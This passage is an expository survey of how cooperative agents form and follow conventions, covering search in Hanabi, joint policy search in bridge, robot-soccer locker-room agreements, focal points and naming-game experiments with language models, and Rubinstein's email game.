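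With this limit alone, the players could search only rarely, because the range is often too large at the time of the move. But it usually shrinks afterwards. Suppose Ann searches on her first turn and then gives Ben a hint. The hint rules out every hand that doesn't fit it, which might cut ten million possibilities to 100,000, and later events cut them further. Lerer and colleagues therefore let Ben delay his belief update. He repeats Ann's first search only when the number of possible hands at that turn has fallen below the limit. Until then he cannot interpret her move properly, so he follows the blueprint while she keeps searching. This way, at least one player can always search. If the limit is zero, Ben never repeats Ann's searches, and the method reduces to single-agent search.

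The limit controls how much computation the team spends. With SmartBot as the blueprint, the results in two-player Hanabi were:

| Maximum range | Turns with search | Simulated games per game played | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single-agent) | 50.0% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65.1% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 180 million | 24.48 |

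From the top row to the bottom, the number of simulations rises 1,200-fold and the score by 0.27 points.

### What search gained, and what it cost

Lerer and colleagues tried both methods on several two-player blueprints. The table below shows average scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets. DQN is a network they trained by self-play, and SAD is the Simplified Action Decoder. The multi-agent searches used a maximum range of 2,000.

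| Blueprint | No search | Single-agent search | Multi-agent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| DQN | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

There are no reliable statistics for the best human players, but experienced players guessed that a top pair aiming for perfect scores might get them in 60% to 70% of games.

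For SmartBot and SAD, more than four fifths of the total gain came from letting one player search. Single-agent search also took much less computation, at about 2 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) per game with SmartBot, compared with about 90 for multi-agent search at a maximum range of 10,000.

Search also helped larger teams. With one member searching, SAD's average score rose from 23.99 to 24.61 with three players and from 23.01 to 23.91 with five. Even the hat code WTFWThat improved, to 24.83 with three players, 24.96 with four and 24.94 with five. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) still listed those three scores as the best known for these team sizes.

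A team can keep some of the benefit without searching during play. Lerer and colleagues trained a network, CloneBot, to imitate the moves of a searcher that used SmartBot as its blueprint. Two copies of CloneBot averaged 23.32 with no search, compared with SmartBot's 22.99. The searcher's departures had become part of a new blueprint that both players shared. When a single player searched from this new blueprint, the average rose to 24.37.

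### Cheaper and deeper searches

SPARTA tracks every hand the searcher might hold, which becomes impossible in games with more hidden information. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact list of hands with a neural network that predicts the hidden hand. It also stops each simulation after a few moves and uses the blueprint's estimate of the points still to come. In ordinary two-player Hanabi, exact search raised the blueprint's average score from 24.08 to 24.52 and took 215 seconds per game, while the learned version reached 24.48 in 47 seconds. With seven cards per player, exact search ran out of memory, but the learned version still raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

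The network's predictions hold only for partners who follow the blueprint, so this method also allows only one player to search. When both players used it independently, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. In the same experiments, the score after search depended heavily on the starting blueprint. Exact search raised a weak blueprint's average from 15.38 to 19.53, a much larger gain than any strong blueprint made, but the result was still far below what a well-trained team scored without search. The best blueprint rose from 24.42 to 24.66, the highest two-player self-play score reported up to then.

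All these searches assume that everyone returns to the blueprint after the move under consideration, so they miss a departure that helps only if a teammate answers it with another departure. Checking every pair of rules for two successive moves in Hanabi would mean comparing about 20²⁰ possibilities. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that avoids listing them. Before a move, a program draws possible hands from the public belief and briefly retrains a copy of the blueprint network on them. If the retrained policy beats the blueprint by a set margin in test simulations, all the players use it for the next few moves.

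Because this search needs only public information, every player could in principle repeat it and get the same new policy. In the experiments, Fickinger and colleagues ran it once and gave the players the result. In normal Hanabi, the search averaged 24.62, against 24.61 for multi-agent SPARTA with the same blueprint. In a harder version with two information tokens instead of eight, it averaged 23.76 against 23.67, and got a perfect score in 31% of games against 27%. The difference in average score is less than twice its standard error, so this is weak evidence at best that joint departures help. A move took about 180 seconds, compared with 4 for single-agent SPARTA.

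Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, found a way for everyone to search without repeating anyone else's search. In their *mirror descent search*, each player estimates the value q(a) of each action as before, but then only shifts the blueprint's probabilities towards the better actions:

new π(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(η q(a))

The step size η sets how far the policy moves from the blueprint. Suppose the blueprint takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the second looks half a point better. The second action's probability rises to 0.15 with η = 1 and to 0.94 with η = 10. Ordinary search is the extreme case, in which the player switches completely to whichever action looks best.

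Small steps help because teammates who interpret an action using the blueprint are only slightly wrong. Sokota and colleagues proved that if the blueprint gives every action some probability, and all players update at once with a small enough η, the team's expected score cannot fall. The theorem doesn't give a threshold for η, and it assumes accurate estimates. It also doesn't cover the Hanabi experiments, where players took the single most probable action after the update. Even so, the method matched or beat searches based on public beliefs in those experiments, using about a hundredth of the search time.

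The penalty for straying from human-like play, described in the previous section, restrains an agent in a similar way. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added such a penalty to SPARTA, and the resulting policy predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation network while scoring much better in self-play.

### Departures that explain themselves

Sometimes people depart from a convention without an agreed search procedure and rely on their partner to work out why. In one call to the emergency services in Oregon, the caller asked for a pizza. The dispatcher said it was the wrong number, but when the caller insisted, the dispatcher realised that someone dangerous was in the room and began asking questions the caller could answer while appearing to order food. The caller would not have tried this if they had expected the dispatcher to follow the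 usual practice and hang up.

*Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) uses the call to introduce the term *self-explaining deviation* for an action so unlikely under the blueprint that it looks like a mistake, but which a trusting partner can explain in only one way.

They illustrate it with a small game. Alice is on a balcony and Bob stands below beside a lever, which either puts out a trampoline or releases a tiger. Alice can see which it is and chooses whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumps, and then decides whether to pull the lever. If she jumps, she survives only if he pulls it and a trampoline comes out. If a tiger comes out, it eats him.

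Suppose their convention is that Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because Bob won't pull if Alice jumps, and if he pulls when she hasn't jumped, he gains nothing and may be eaten. An agent searching alone would therefore never leave this convention. But if Bob sees Alice jump and trusts her judgement, he can conclude that there is a trampoline, since jumping would be senseless if there were a tiger. Alice can predict this reasoning, so she can jump.

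Bob can't use Bayes' rule with the blueprint's probabilities here, because Alice never jumps under the blueprint. Instead, he looks for a case in which a jump could help.

Learning algorithms rarely find this solution. The chance of a trampoline was 10%, and the best joint policy averaged 0.1 points. Two of 20 training runs with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, found that policy, as did none of the 24 runs with another method, QMIX. The rest learned never to jump.

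### The formal conditions

Hu and colleagues assume that players act in turn, that everyone sees every action, and that Bob needs no private information to choose his response. Let π be the blueprint, b the public belief, and s₁ what Alice has seen. A pair of actions, a₁ for Alice and a₂ for Bob, is a self-explaining deviation if it meets three conditions:

- q(b, s₁, a₁, a₂) ≥ q(b, s₁). Given what Alice knows, the team can expect at least as many points if the two take these actions and then return to the blueprint as if they follow the blueprint throughout.
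- P(a₁ | π, b) ≤ ε, where ε is a small number. Alice's action is very unlikely under the blueprint, so Bob will notice the departure.
- a₂ comes from f(b, a₁). Bob's response depends only on the public belief and on Alice's action, so Alice can predict it.

The designer chooses the response function f. In the algorithm that Hu and colleagues built, IMPROVISED, it rests on this score for each pair of actions:

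score(a₁, a₂) = average over s₁ of max{ q(b, s₁, a₁, a₂), q(b, s₁) }

The maximum is there because Alice would use the pair only when it beat the blueprint. Suppose, for illustration, that any disaster in the trampoline game loses the team 10 points. If Alice jumped and Bob pulled the lever regardless of what she had seen, the team would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9 points. But Alice would stay where she is if she saw a tiger, scoring 0, so the pair's score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Jumping when Bob doesn't pull is always a disaster, so Alice would never use that pair, and it scores 0. Bob therefore responds to a jump by pulling the lever.

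Two responses can also score equally well. If Alice's odd action would make sense in one situation with response y and in another with response z, Bob can't tell which response she wants. IMPROVISED therefore has Alice assume that Bob chooses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. She departs from the blueprint only if she still expects a higher score than she would get by following it.

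### The finesse

The best-known self-explaining deviation in Hanabi is the finesse. Bard and colleagues describe one that uses a single information token to get two cards played. Ann, Ben and Cal take turns in that order. Cal holds a red 2, but nobody has played the red 1. The white stack is at 1, so a white 2 would be playable. Ann tells Cal that the card is a 2.

By the usual convention, a hinted card is playable, so Cal will take it for the white 2 and play it. Ben can see that it is the red 2 and would fail. The only good explanation for a sensible teammate giving this hint is that Ben himself holds the red 1. Players expect that card to be in a predictable position, normally that of the newest card, so Ben plays his newest card without having had any hint about it, and it is the red 1. Cal, still following the usual convention, then plays the red 2, which succeeds because Ben departed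 from the convention.

A finesse works only if the third player responds in the ordinary way. Hu and colleagues looked for situations where a finesse was possible and forced the first two players to carry it out. When the players were networks trained by self-play, Other-Play or off-belief learning, the third player completed it in only 32% to 43% of cases. A network that imitated human players completed it in 86%. The learned conventions apparently didn't include the firm expectation that a hinted card is playable, so a finesse that would be clever in a human team would usually be a mistake with these networks.

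The researchers therefore used the human-imitating network as the blueprint and picked 200 of the situations in which a finesse was possible. The players performed no finesses when they followed the blueprint, 15 with single-agent SPARTA, and 51 with IMPROVISED. The IMPROVISED count rose to 62 when Bob ranked responses by how often they would improve on the blueprint instead of by how much. The average score in those games rose from 17.52 to 18.58 when he ranked by how much and to 18.36 when he ranked by how often. Some of the remaining situations may have offered a better move than a finesse.

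In 100 complete games, IMPROVISED performed 29 finesses and SPARTA performed 3. Hu and colleagues say expert humans would perform far more. The team's average score rose from 17.8 without search to 23.54, but finesses can't account for most of that gain, because they occurred in fewer than one game in three and each gains only a card or two. IMPROVISED also finds other joint departures from the convention, which the researchers had more trouble interpreting.

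The experiments made the task easier than it is for people. For the finesse tests, the program considered only hints to the third player and plays by the second, so the designers had already told it roughly what to look for. In the complete games, the program calculated the response function once and shared it between Ann and Ben, who would each have to derive it alone in a real game. Hu and colleagues report that the result was stable enough across random seeds to justify this. A complete game took 10 to 12 hours on 20 processor cores and two graphics processors.

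### How much the partner has to know

A self-explaining deviation needs no prior agreement about the particular action, but both partners must know the blueprint, or Bob won't notice that anything unusual has happened. They must also hold the same public belief and use the same response function, because if Bob just follows the blueprint, Alice will die when she jumps.

Bob must also believe that Alice acted on purpose. Suppose she always jumps when there is a trampoline, but also jumps by accident in 1% of the games with a tiger. When Bob sees a jump, the probability of a trampoline is 92%. If she jumps by accident in 10% of the tiger games, the probability drops to 53%. The technique therefore suits partners who rarely slip. It also conflicts with the previous section's remedy for occasional slips, which was to treat a surprising action as possible noise.

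Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, built a logic that records who knows whose strategy as a list of sequences. The sequence "Ann, Ben, Cal", for example, means that Ann knows that Ben knows Cal's strategy. In a Hanabi position that they analyse, Ben learns something new from Ann's action if he knows her strategy. Ann can take that action safely only if she knows that he knows it.

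Sierra Miranda and Studer show that agents who must all choose the same one of two values can be sure of succeeding only if their strategies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Multi-agent search makes strategies common knowledge by fixing the procedure and the seed in advance. Single-agent search requires much less, because the searcher has to know its teammates' policies but they don't need to know how it searches.

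### Changing several policies at once

Bridge partners have a similar problem to Alice and Bob's. Each partner sees only their own 13 cards and has to convey their strength through bids, most of which have a meaning only by convention. If one partner adopts a better meaning for a bid and the other doesn't, the pair does worse. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) presents a method that looks for changes to both partners' policies together.

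Recalculating the value of the whole game for every combination of changes would be slow. They proved that the total effect of any set of changes is a sum over the situations h in which a player's rule has changed:

new value − old value = Σₕ P_new(h) × [value of the new choice at h − value of the old choice at h]

P_new(h) is the probability of reaching h under the changed policies. The program calculates both values in the brackets assuming that everyone follows the old policies afterwards, so it can calculate them once and reuse them.

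In the signalling game from the first section, for example, your card is equally likely to be playable or precious. Suppose your teammate always hints colour and you always keep the card, so the team succeeds half the time. If your teammate starts to hint rank for playable cards, the team gains nothing while you still keep every card. Nor does it help if only you change, by playing after a rank hint, because your teammate never gives one. If you both change, you receive a rank hint with probability 0.5 and succeed where you would have failed, so the sum is 0.5 and the team succeeds every time.

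Joint policy search tries changing the team's policy in one situation, then also in a situation that can follow from it, and so on to a set depth. It keeps the best combination of changes, or changes nothing if no combination helps, so it can never lower the team's value in games small enough for exact calculation. In one such game, a player sends six binary signals to tell a partner which of 64 numbers they hold. A standard method that improves one player's policy at a time communicated the number correctly 85% of the time on average, and adding joint policy search raised this to 100%. In the largest miniature bridge game tested, the search raised the score from 2.60 to 2.74, but the best known solution scores 2.89, so the search can still get stuck on a weaker solution.

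Full bridge is too large for exact calculation, and it has opponents, so the guarantee no longer applies. Tian and colleagues trained a bidding network using a sampled version of the search in about 5% of training games. Against ten other networks that had learned by self-play, it won by 0.66 International Match Points (IMPs, the standard measure of a bridge margin) per deal. The margin was 0.37 when the search could change only one partner's policy and 0.27 with no search. Against WBridge5, a program that has won several computer championships, the network won by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. Computer bridge researchers consider a margin of 0.1 significant.

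The comparison covers only the bidding. A solver that could see all four hands then calculated how many tricks each side would take, and WBridge5 was not designed for that kind of scoring. Still, the gap between 0.66 and 0.37 supports the claim that changing both partners' policies together finds improvements that changing only one misses. The search takes place during training, and both partners then play with the finished network. Neither has to guess the reason for an unusual bid, because the changes are already part of their shared policy.

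## Where does a team's convention come from?

A team's convention can come from four main sources. A developer can give every member the same policy, as when bridge partners play with copies of one trained network. Members can also agree on a convention before play, settle on an option because it stands out or worked last time, or develop one through many separate encounters that nobody plans. These sources differ in what they make common knowledge, and so in how much a member can safely infer from a teammate's action.

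### Agreement in the locker room

A soccer team can discuss everything before the game and at half-time, but very little during play. In *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, Stone and Veloso (1999) studied teams of programs that likewise alternate between full communication and almost none. While the team can talk freely, it fixes a set of rules, which Stone and Veloso call a *locker-room agreement*, and every member remembers an identical copy.

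They built such a team, CMUnited-97, for a soccer simulator in which a separate program controls each player. All 22 players share one channel. A player can act every 100 milliseconds but can hear at most one message every 200 milliseconds, so if all the others sent messages as fast as possible, it would hear about one in 42. A player that stopped to negotiate would stand still while the game went on.

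The agreement divides the work into *roles*, such as left midfielder, and a *formation* contains one role for each player. No role belongs to a particular player. A role sets a home position, a range within which the player may choose where to stand, and a wider range beyond which the player has left the role. Formations also group roles into units, such as the defence, and each unit's captain can tell its other players which opponents to mark.

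Players can swap roles without asking anyone. The agreement ranks the roles in each unit by importance, and a player may move only into a role that ranks above its own, unless chasing the ball has pulled it out of position. This lets a teammate fill an important role that falls empty without letting players leave important roles for minor ones. Each player also weighs the benefit of a swap against the energy it would spend running across the field.

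CMUnited-97 can also change formation without the players communicating. The team starts with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards (4-4-2). If it is behind by at least as many goals as there are minutes left, it switches to an attacking 3-3-4. If it is ahead by that many, it switches to a defensive 8-2-0. Each player tracks the score and the clock, so they all switch at the same time.

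The agreement contains *set plays* for recurring situations such as corner kicks. The referee's call triggers the play, which lists several spots on the field and what to do at each. Every player calculates which assignment of roles to spots needs the least total movement from the formation's home positions. Since they all do the same calculation, each knows which spot to take. A player returns to its normal role after kicking the ball or after a fixed time.

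The agreement also covers how teammates communicate. Each message gives the sender's number and role, the recipient, a coded time stamp, the formation the sender believes the team is using, and the time the team adopted it. If a question goes to the whole team, the players stagger their answers by player number. In tests with ten teammates, an average of 8.1 answers got through this way, compared with one when everybody answered at once.

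When one player orders a change of formation that no public event has triggered, the change takes time to spread. A player who hears of a more recent formation adopts it, and one who hears of an outdated formation corrects the sender. When a midfielder announced a change once, the whole team took 1.3 seconds on average to switch. When the goalkeeper did so from the far end of the field, where fewer players could hear, it took 3.4 seconds on average and 23.8 at worst. The locker-room agreement therefore makes the list of formations common knowledge, but the formation in force is not always common knowledge, so Stone and Veloso designed the players to cope with temporary disagreement and never to wait for a reply.

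In 38 test games against a team with rigid positions and no set plays, the team with flexible positions and set plays won 34, drew 3 and lost 1, scoring 223 goals to 82. With only flexible positions it won 26 games and lost 6, and with only set plays it won 28 and lost 5. The rigid team also had a shared plan, so these results show the value of a flexible agreement over a rigid one but give little evidence of how a team would do with no agreement.

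CMUnited-97 finished fourth of 29 teams in the simulator league of RoboCup-97, an international robot soccer competition. It won five of its seven games and scored 62 goals to 14. One win was 6–0 against the researchers' second entry, which lacked the flexible positions, role swaps and set plays but had won its first four games by a combined 49–4. Before the semi-final, the researchers saw how strong the next opponent was and rewrote the agreement to make the team start more defensively. CMUnited-97 still lost 6–0, to players who had found a way to kick the ball harder than anyone expected. That opponent scored more than six goals against every other team it played.

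### Conventions that people write down

Some human Hanabi players have made agreement before play more formal. H-Group, an online group that began in February 2016, agrees on a set of conventions at the start of each game. As the set grew, members documented it on a public website.

H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* takes about an hour to read. It teaches newcomers that a hint means either that a card is playable or that it should be saved from being discarded. Every hint is about a single card, even if it applies to several. Players also keep track of each player's oldest unhinted card, called the *chop*, because that player will normally discard it next.

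The group maintains these rules like a technical standard, naming moves so that players can look them up and discuss them, and announcing changes in a dedicated chat channel. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* tells beginners not to rush through the advanced material, because the extra complexity causes mistakes and miscommunications that often outweigh the gains from clever moves. It also describes the rules as defaults that experienced players may override.

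Other groups have written rival systems, such as *Turbo*. MIT ESP's *Hanabi II* (2023), a class handout, borrows ideas from H-Group but says its version is "not exactly compatible with the source". It also says that teams without agreed conventions struggle to score more than 20 points, which is close to the 20.9 average of level-1 agents trained with off-belief learning.

A published rulebook cannot create common knowledge by itself, because there are several systems. You may know what H-Group players mean by a hint without knowing whether your partner is one of them or has read last month's changes. If you have both studied the system, you can agree to all its rules by naming it before the game. Most of the work is in studying it, which Chen, a player who took up the H-Group conventions in August 2020, describes as learning a new game.

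### One developer builds the whole team

For most of the artificial Hanabi players described so far, a developer trained or programmed all the members of a team together and built each one to assume that the others follow the same policy, so the players never agreed on a convention themselves.

Lerer and colleagues defend this assumption for factory robots and for one company's self-driving cars, but add that in general "an agent's model of others may not be perfect".

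The factory is the stronger example because one operator controls every robot, can update them all during the same stoppage, and can keep other machines out. Cars from one company share the road with other companies' cars and with human drivers, so even if the whole fleet runs one policy, some of the traffic around it does not. If an update reaches some cars before others, the fleet will run two policies for a while. The cars could still rely on each other in situations where both versions behave the same way, but they would need a way to identify those situations.

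The team's members need to share the same trained policy. Sharing a developer, or even the same code, isn't enough, as the poor cross-play scores of agents from separate training runs showed.

Players with identical policies can also receive different inputs. Stone and Veloso tested their coded time stamps against a team that repeated old messages to cause confusion. All their players followed the same rule, which was to ignore any message whose time stamp was more than a second out. Every player who heard one of the 73 false messages ignored it, but the players also ignored one genuine message because the sender's internal clock had drifted by more than a second.

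An agent built this way usually has no evidence of its own that its teammates share its policy. Its developer has that evidence, and the agent would behave the same way, at least at first, if the assumption were false. The assumption is therefore only as reliable as the developer's control over which agents are on the team.

### What stands out, and what worked last time

People can sometimes coordinate without an agreement or a common designer. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City without communicating. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station is well known as a meeting place, though it is otherwise no better for this purpose than a library or a bar. Such a solution is now called a *focal point*, or Schelling point.

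In another of Schelling's questions, three people each had to write the letters A, B and C in some order, and would win only if all three chose the same order. Nine of the 12 people in the first position chose "ABC", as did 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. If one person were drawn at random from each group, all three would write "ABC" about 55% of the time, while three people choosing an order at random would agree less than 3% of the time. When people had to match on heads or tails, about 70% said "heads", so a random pair would match 58% of the time, only slightly more often than if they tossed coins.

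Unlike an announcement, a focal point doesn't create common knowledge, so each person has to guess that the other will notice the same option and expect them to notice it too. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation for how people do this. In one, a person predicts what a less sophisticated partner would pick and bases their own choice on that prediction. In the other, each person asks what the two of them should do as a team. Either way, both must see the options in similar terms. For example, two programs that store the same ten levers in different orders may not agree on which lever comes first.

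Lewis treated precedent as an important source of salience. If a group has solved a problem once, that solution stands out because everyone remembers it, and each repetition strengthens the expectation that people will use it again. This helps explain why conventions last, and why similar groups can have different ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites survey data from over 300 Indian villages on how landowners and labourers divide the harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and sizes of holdings.

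Precedent works only if people agree on what the precedent was. Suppose two friends ate at a Thai restaurant last week because one of them chose it. This week, that friend goes back there while the other waits somewhere else, thinking it is their turn to choose.

### Learning a convention from outcomes

Agents with no shared history can build one by playing together repeatedly. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; originally from 1996) studies how they might do this when they see only the results of each other's actions.

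In the simplest example, Ann and Ben each go left or right, and earn a point if they choose the same side. Each counts how often the other has gone each way, starting at one for each side, and goes whichever way the other seems more likely to go. A player whose two counts are equal chooses at random.

In the first case, Ann and Ben can see each other's choices. If their first choices match, they will match forever. If Ann goes left and Ben goes right, each expects the other to repeat that choice, so both switch and they fail to match again. Each has now seen the other go left and right equally often, so both choose at random again. The probability that they have still not coordinated therefore halves every two rounds.

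Now suppose that each move goes wrong 10% of the time and that they see only where the other ends up. If Ben ends up on the right, Ann can't be sure that he meant to go there, so she uses Bayes' rule to split the new observation between the two possibilities. Here are her counts if Ann first goes left, Ben goes right, and nobody's move fails:

| | Ann's count for "Ben goes left" | Ann's count for "Ben goes right" | Ann's next choice |
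|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | random (left) |
| After seeing Ben on the right | 1.10 | 1.90 | right |
| After seeing Ben on the left | 1.94 | 2.06 | right |

In the second round, Ann already thinks that Ben prefers the right, so when she sees him on the left, she thinks it slightly more likely that his move failed. Her counts stay unequal, as do Ben's, which mirror hers. They keep missing each other until one of their moves does fail. Boutilier's simulations confirmed that agents with more reliable actions therefore take longer to coordinate. One remedy is to let them choose at random whenever two options look almost equally good. Another is to ignore prior beliefs when splitting each observation between the two counts. Ann then always adds 0.9 to the count for the side where she sees Ben and 0.1 to the other, and her counts return to 2 and 2.

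Agents that learn in this way never quite finish learning. They have to keep updating their counts and recalculating what to do, and a run of failed moves can disrupt a settled pattern. Boutilier wanted them to reach a true convention, which they could then follow without further computation. To do this, both agents must know that they have settled on the same convention, so they have to decide when to stop learning based on evidence available to both.

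Boutilier's rule uses only the outcome both agents can see. If both end up on the left, "both go left" explains this better than "both go right", and each knows that the other can tell. They go left from then on, even in the unlikely case that both had tried to go right and failed. If each also used its private knowledge of what it had attempted, they might settle on different conventions and never reconsider.

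The rule can't choose between two solutions that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The experimental results come from small simulated games, and Boutilier described them as only suggestive. The agents also know the game from the start, and their designer gives them all the same procedure for learning which side to use and for deciding when to stop.

### Conventions among language models

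A convention can also spread through a population when no member interacts with the whole group. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which players are paired at random and each pair tries to pick the same name from a list. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses this game with language models.

Each population had 24 agents, all running the same model. Agents chose from a list of ten letters, which was shuffled for each agent at every turn. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent was given a record of its last five interactions but not told that it belonged to a population. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population used one letter by population round 15, where a round is a batch of pairings that grows with the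 size of the population. The older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing among 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even when models showed no preference on their first turn. The cause in Llama 3.1 became clear when agents could choose only Q or M. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next in 85% of cases. When the letters were swapped throughout, it chose Q in only 45%. The bias appeared only after agents had some history to respond to, and each further interaction increased M's advantage.

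Larger groups make the result more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extracted the probabilities with which four models choose between two words after every possible history, then used them to simulate populations too large to run directly. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out as the group grows, and the model's bias then determines the word. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

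Anagnou and Salge argue that such a result is no longer a norm because it is no longer arbitrary. They require that similar groups could have ended up with different solutions. Lewis's definition is more lenient. It requires only that everyone would have wanted to follow the alternative if the others had done so. This holds in some of the simulations, where the losing word would have been stable if a population had started with it.

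It is also unclear how much of a convention the agents work out by interacting. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known result. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that such contamination alone cannot explain dynamics that differ from model to model.

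A larger test supports part of each position. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with twelve open models small enough for one consumer graphics card, and ten of them formed conventions. With five models, the agents matched in every one of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list, so they had nothing to negotiate. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, the same models still converged on the same name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions. Without the shuffling they had needed 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention. A standard simulation whose agents have no initial preferences needs about 2,076 interactions.

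The models therefore adjust to one another, but they start from a shared preference. Every agent in a population is a copy of one model, so they all tend to favor the same names, which gives them a focal point. Populations that mix different models might take longer to agree, but these experiments don't test that. Networks that learn a language through play need far more interactions. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents succeeded in 96% to 99% of their interactions on a larger naming task, after an average of 100,000 interactions per agent.

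Anagnou and Salge also object that the experimenters told the agents they would be rewarded for matching. The experiments show that language models can form a convention when they have a reason to, but not which conventions they would form on their own. The objection matters less for a cooperative team, because its designer supplies the reward anyway.

Once a population has settled on a convention, a minority that never switches can overturn it. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other name. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without outside pressure. In laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

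None of these agents has common knowledge of the convention. Each knows only that its last few partners used a certain name, yet the convention usually holds. This supports the critics who think Lewis demanded too much by requiring common knowledge. But a mismatch in the naming game does little harm, and the agents soon get another chance to coordinate.

### When a message might not arrive

Common knowledge matters more when a player loses more by acting alone. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with the *electronic mail game*. In a version with invented numbers, Ann and Ben have an old plan that is right on most days. On the other days a new plan is better, but only Ann finds out. Each earns 1 point if both follow the right plan and 0 if both follow the wrong one. If they follow different plans, the one using the new plan loses 2 points and the other earns 0.

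On days when the new plan is better, Ann's computer emails Ben's. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many emails their own computer has sent. Assuming that Ann keeps to the old plan on ordinary days, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. If Ben receives nothing, it is almost certainly an ordinary day, so he follows the old plan.
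2. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation. Either her email got lost (probability 1%), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (99% of 1%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Ben follows the old plan. Even if he would switch in the other case, she can expect only 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51 points from switching, so she follows the old plan as well.
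3. Suppose Ben's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back. It is slightly more likely that the confirmation got lost than that Ann's reply did. If it got lost, Ann is in the position of step 2 and follows the old plan, so he does too.

The same argument applies after any number of emails. After a hundred, both know that the new plan is better, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but neither switches. If the kind of day were common knowledge, they could both switch and earn the point.

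Real teams don't necessarily need perfect communication. In Rubinstein's game, the player who switches alone bears the whole loss, whereas a cooperative team shares its reward. Suppose a mismatch costs both players 2 points, and they have agreed that Ann will switch whenever the new plan is better and Ben will switch if he gets any email. On days when the new plan is better, they average 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 points. If Ann hears nothing back, she expects −0.51 from switching but about −1 from keeping to the old plan, because Ben may well have switched. So she follows the agreement. They have to make that agreement first, since always using the old plan is also stable.

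The endless confirmations also cause trouble, because a missing one gives Ann a reason to doubt that Ben will switch. If she sent a single email and the system used no confirmations, she would be 99% sure that he had received it. Ben would switch if he received it, so switching would be worth 0.97 points to her even under the original rewards. The argument also assumes that both players follow the reasoning through every step and expect each other to do so.

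Stone and Veloso's soccer players act on one announcement without waiting for confirmation, even though this leaves the team uncoordinated for a second or two. They need no message when they change formation based on the score and the game clock.

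## Why is adopting a convention a different problem from finding the best one?

An agent that joins an established group has to work with the convention it finds there. A developer who controls every member can instead look for the joint policy that earns the most. Let V(π₁, …, πₙ) be the reward the team can expect if its members follow policies π₁ to πₙ, and let π₋ᵢ stand for the policies of everyone except agent i. The newcomer and the developer then face different problems:

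- The newcomer takes π₋ᵢ as fixed and chooses πᵢ to maximise V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ). The solution is a best response.
- The developer chooses π₁, …, πₙ together to maximise V(π₁, …, πₙ). The solution is the best joint policy for the team.

The developer can always do at least as well as the newcomer, since it could leave π₋ᵢ as it is and change only πᵢ. But the newcomer controls only πᵢ, so it can't benefit from a better joint policy unless the others change too.

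A newcomer can treat teammates with fixed policies as part of the environment, as in single-agent search. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is exact only while the teammates keep their policies. If they are learning too, the newcomer's environment changes whenever their policies change.

### How much harder the joint problem is

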